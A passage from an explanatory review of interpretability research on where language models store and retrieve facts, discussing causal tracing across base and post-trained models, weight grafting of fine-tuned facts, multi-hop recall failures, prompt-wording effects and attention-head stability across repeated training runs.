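Suppose the scores in a map run from −4 to 6. Every score below 1 then becomes 0. A state that raises the score from −4 to 0.9 covers nearly half the range, but the map shows it as identical to a state with no effect. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the best state at the early site recovered a little under half of the lost probability. Probability and these scores are on different scales, but an early site of similar relative strength could easily disappear from these maps.

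Large parts of the maps also agree by construction. In any model, copying a state before the subject has no effect, because most pairs are identical there, and copying the last token's state at the final layer always restores the answer. Both facts would raise the correlation even if post-training had changed the layers in between.

Some individual entries differed. The largest gap between the Llama base and Instruct maps was 0.5, at a subject or object token in statements about which of two numbers is smaller. Given the width of the bins, the underlying scores must differ by at least a fifth of the full range. For statements about cities, the largest gap at subject and object tokens was 0.2. The evidence is therefore stronger for a similar overall pattern than for identical locations.

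The test can't detect a change in module type either. Du and colleagues copied whole hidden states, so the map might look the same even if post-training had moved some of the processing from MLP layers to attention at the same depth. Choe and colleagues traced the modules separately in the distilled DeepSeek models, and the main pattern remained in the two cases where the base model had also been traced.

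Two other findings fit the idea that post-training leaves locations mostly alone. Yona and colleagues report that the neurons they linked to individual entities remained stable through instruction tuning. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, examined the weights themselves. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix W into directions in its input and output (V and U) and the strength of the connection between each pair of directions (Σ):

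W = UΣVᵀ

They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its instruction-tuned version and with the DeepSeek model distilled from it. In both cases, post-training changed the matrices approximately like this:

W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

The factor α was nearly the same in all layers, so the main strengths grew or shrank together, and Q rotated the input and output directions in the same way. The main exception was the output matrix of the attention layers, which changed more in strength than the other matrices in the distilled model. The ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same design but different pretraining data, did not have this regular relationship to the mathematical model.

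This makes it less likely that post-training reorganizes the whole network, but it doesn't rule out changes to particular facts. A single ROME edit, for example, might hardly affect a summary of all the weights.

### Judging a statement and recalling a fact

A more basic problem is that the statements in Du and colleagues' test already contain the answer. A model judging "The city of Seattle is in France" has to compare two things in the prompt, whereas a model completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. The two largest sets of statements for Llama also concern numbers, such as whether seventy-eight is larger than seventy-three, and require no knowledge about a named subject.

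*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) gives a reason to take this difference seriously. The study searched for attention heads and MLP neurons that a model needs for one fact in one kind of task. For example, removing these components should stop the model from answering "What is the capital of France?" without affecting its ability to judge whether Paris is the capital, or its knowledge of other capitals.

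Researchers found components specific to one fact and one task in versions of OLMo-2 and Gemma-2. In a test of OLMo-2-7B on countries' official languages, removing the components for a given fact and task lowered accuracy on that fact in that task by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by no more than 8%. Because the search favored task-specific components, the result shows that separable components exist but doesn't rule out that the tasks also share some. Post-training could therefore change the components used for recall while leaving those used for judging statements in place.

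Elhelo and colleagues also followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, in six kinds of task. If all tasks drew on one store, a fact the model could use in one task should soon be usable in any other task it had learned. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the fact was not usable soon enough to meet their criterion. The criterion is strict because they counted a task as learned once the model could handle a quarter of the facts in it. Some failures may therefore reflect a task the model was still learning rather than a separately stored fact.

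*The Future of Facts* (2026) similarly reports that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. Repeating Du and colleagues' comparison with incomplete sentences would therefore test a different ability, one much closer to the original GPT result.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

The models in these comparisons had probably learned most of the tested facts before post-training began. Du and colleagues included statements from the fine-tuning data, but at least some of these were well-known facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris. Researchers can look for new knowledge directly by fine-tuning a model on facts it couldn't have learned earlier and comparing the weights before and after.

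Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, did this with Llama 3, Gemma 1.1, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8b. They generated 1,000 sets of invented facts about films and the actors who co-starred in them, and fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 short texts based on them. The models then had to complete a sentence with the second actor's name. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the top five candidates.

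Their method processes a prompt with the original weights but switches to the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens. If this is enough to produce the new answer, the relevant changes must be in weights that the model uses at those tokens. This is closer to testing storage than causal tracing is, because it changes weights rather than temporary states. The results were:

| Where the model used fine-tuned weights | Recall of the new facts |
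|---|---|
| First actor's name only | Partial, apparently strongest in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token only | Much stronger in Llama and Gemma than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Both | Nearly as good as the fully fine-tuned model |
| Everywhere except these two places | Close to zero |

The two places correspond to the early and late sites in GPT. But in the original account, the late site extracts information that earlier layers have added to the subject. Here, the model could sometimes produce the new fact at the last token even though it had processed the actor's name with weights that had never been trained on that fact. Some of the new knowledge must therefore be in weights that act at the late site.

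To find which weights mattered for the facts, Nief and colleagues trained a second version of each model on sentences of the same kind that did not contain the tested relationships, so it learned the task but not the facts. They replaced parts of the second version at the last token with parts from the first, which had learned both. In Llama and Gemma, replacing the output matrix of the attention layers and the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network recovered most of the performance. The other attention weights seemed to matter for the task in general, not for particular facts.

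This fits *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which found that attention patterns changed relatively little when a model learned new facts through fine-tuning. A small simulation in that study suggested that the changes are mainly in the MLP layers. Both studies suggest that MLP layers are important, though Nief and colleagues place some of the important ones much higher in the network than the early site.

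This evidence does not establish that models store fine-tuned facts later than facts from pretraining. Weight grafting needs a version of the model that lacks the fact, so it can't compare the two kinds of fact in the same way. The standard tracing test could compare them if applied to new and old facts in one fine-tuned model. Most of the training texts also followed fixed templates. When Nief and colleagues instead fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, using the new weights at both places again worked nearly as well as using them everywhere, but using them at either place alone worked less well.

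### New facts that a model can't use

The location of a new fact matters less if the model can't use it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen2.5 and LLaMA models on obscure biomedical and academic facts. The models learned nearly all the facts but usually failed questions that required combining two. For example, a model might learn that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3, yet fail to name a drug that targets a gene expressed in embryos.

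Dai and colleagues then copied the state of the entity named in the question from one layer to another and let the model continue from there. This adds no new information to the model, because both states come from the same prompt. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose considerably:

| Model | Single facts | Combined facts | Combined facts after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
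| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |

The last column is an upper limit because it reports results for the layers that worked best. Copying a state from an unrelated fact also helped a little, raising accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 15.0%, far below 44.0%.

The most useful states came from early and late layers, and they worked best when copied into the middle of the network. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between where fine-tuning stores facts and where the model reasons with them. The late-layer result has a simpler explanation. Copying a late state into an earlier layer, called back-patching, runs it through the layers in between a second time, and this also helps with facts from pretraining. The result therefore doesn't show that the late layers store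 the new facts.

This explanation fits the early states less well, because moving one to a later layer skips layers instead of repeating them. The early states must already contain useful information that the model fails to preserve or use in a normal forward pass. This is consistent with new facts being stored in early layers, but the experiment doesn't show which weights supply the information.

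Dai and colleagues also based a training method on this diagnosis. While the model learned the facts, they trained the entity's state halfway up the network to resemble its state three quarters of the way up. Accuracy on combined facts nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two LLaMA models, without any copying at test time. Like successful editing, this improvement is weak evidence of where the model originally stored the facts.

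A model sometimes can't retrieve a new fact simply because of how the request is worded. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of Pythia-410M the capitals of fictional countries using identical statements. Before that, one copy had seen other facts in five formats, such as questions and commands, while the other had seen those facts only as statements.

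Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. On the prompt "- Capital of X:", which was new to both, the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second was never right. The second copy had clearly stored the capitals, so its failure had to come from retrieval.

Jang and colleagues located this failure at the end of the prompt. When they replaced the state just before the answer with the corresponding state from the familiar wording, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name made no difference. The state at the country's name apparently already held adequate information, and the state just before the answer determined whether the model could use it.

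This complicates comparisons between base and post-trained models. Post-training exposes a model to many new kinds of request, so it might improve recall with a particular prompt without changing how the model stores the fact. Researchers also usually trace only facts that a model recalls correctly. If they choose those facts separately for each model, a change in retrieval can shift the average peak by changing which facts are included. Testing both models on the same facts, with several wordings of each, would reduce both problems.

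### Repeating the same training run

Models with the same design and training method can still differ by chance. Trott found that the positions of attention heads varied across repeated training runs of Pythia.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this variation more broadly. They trained 26 kinds of small GPT-like model, with 50 runs of each kind for models with two, four or eight layers, and five runs of each kind for models the size of GPT-2 Small. They gave all the models the same prompts and compared how each head divided its attention between tokens. For each head, they looked for the most similar one in the same layer of every other run:

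stability of a head = average, over the other runs, of its similarity to the best-matching head

A score of 1 means that every other run has a head with the same attention pattern. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and the difference was larger in deeper models. The hidden states that heads add to were much more stable than the heads.

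When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched a head at the same depth, though those in the middle layers often matched a head in a neighbouring layer. This supports comparing models by approximate depth rather than by individual heads. The result also fits *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which found that four training runs had very similar large-scale structure but differed in detail.

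In OLMo, by contrast, the heads in layers 10 to 18 changed roles less often than those in lower and higher layers. Both results can be true, because a head can settle into a role early in one run even if no head in another run has the same role. They also come from different measurements, and neither tests how much a stored fact depends on the head.

The instability may be smaller in models built for practical use. Bali and colleagues found that training with AdamW, a common algorithm that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads much more consistent. Their models were also small, with at most 124 million parameters.

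Tracing facts in models from repeated training runs would show how much the recall site varies by chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides suitable models, with ten runs at each of five sizes and different data orders between runs. If the recall site moved by three layers among ten otherwise identical models, a three-layer gap between two model families would be weak evidence of a real difference. The same test could show whether chance plausibly explains exceptions such as the early attention effect in GPT-2 Large.
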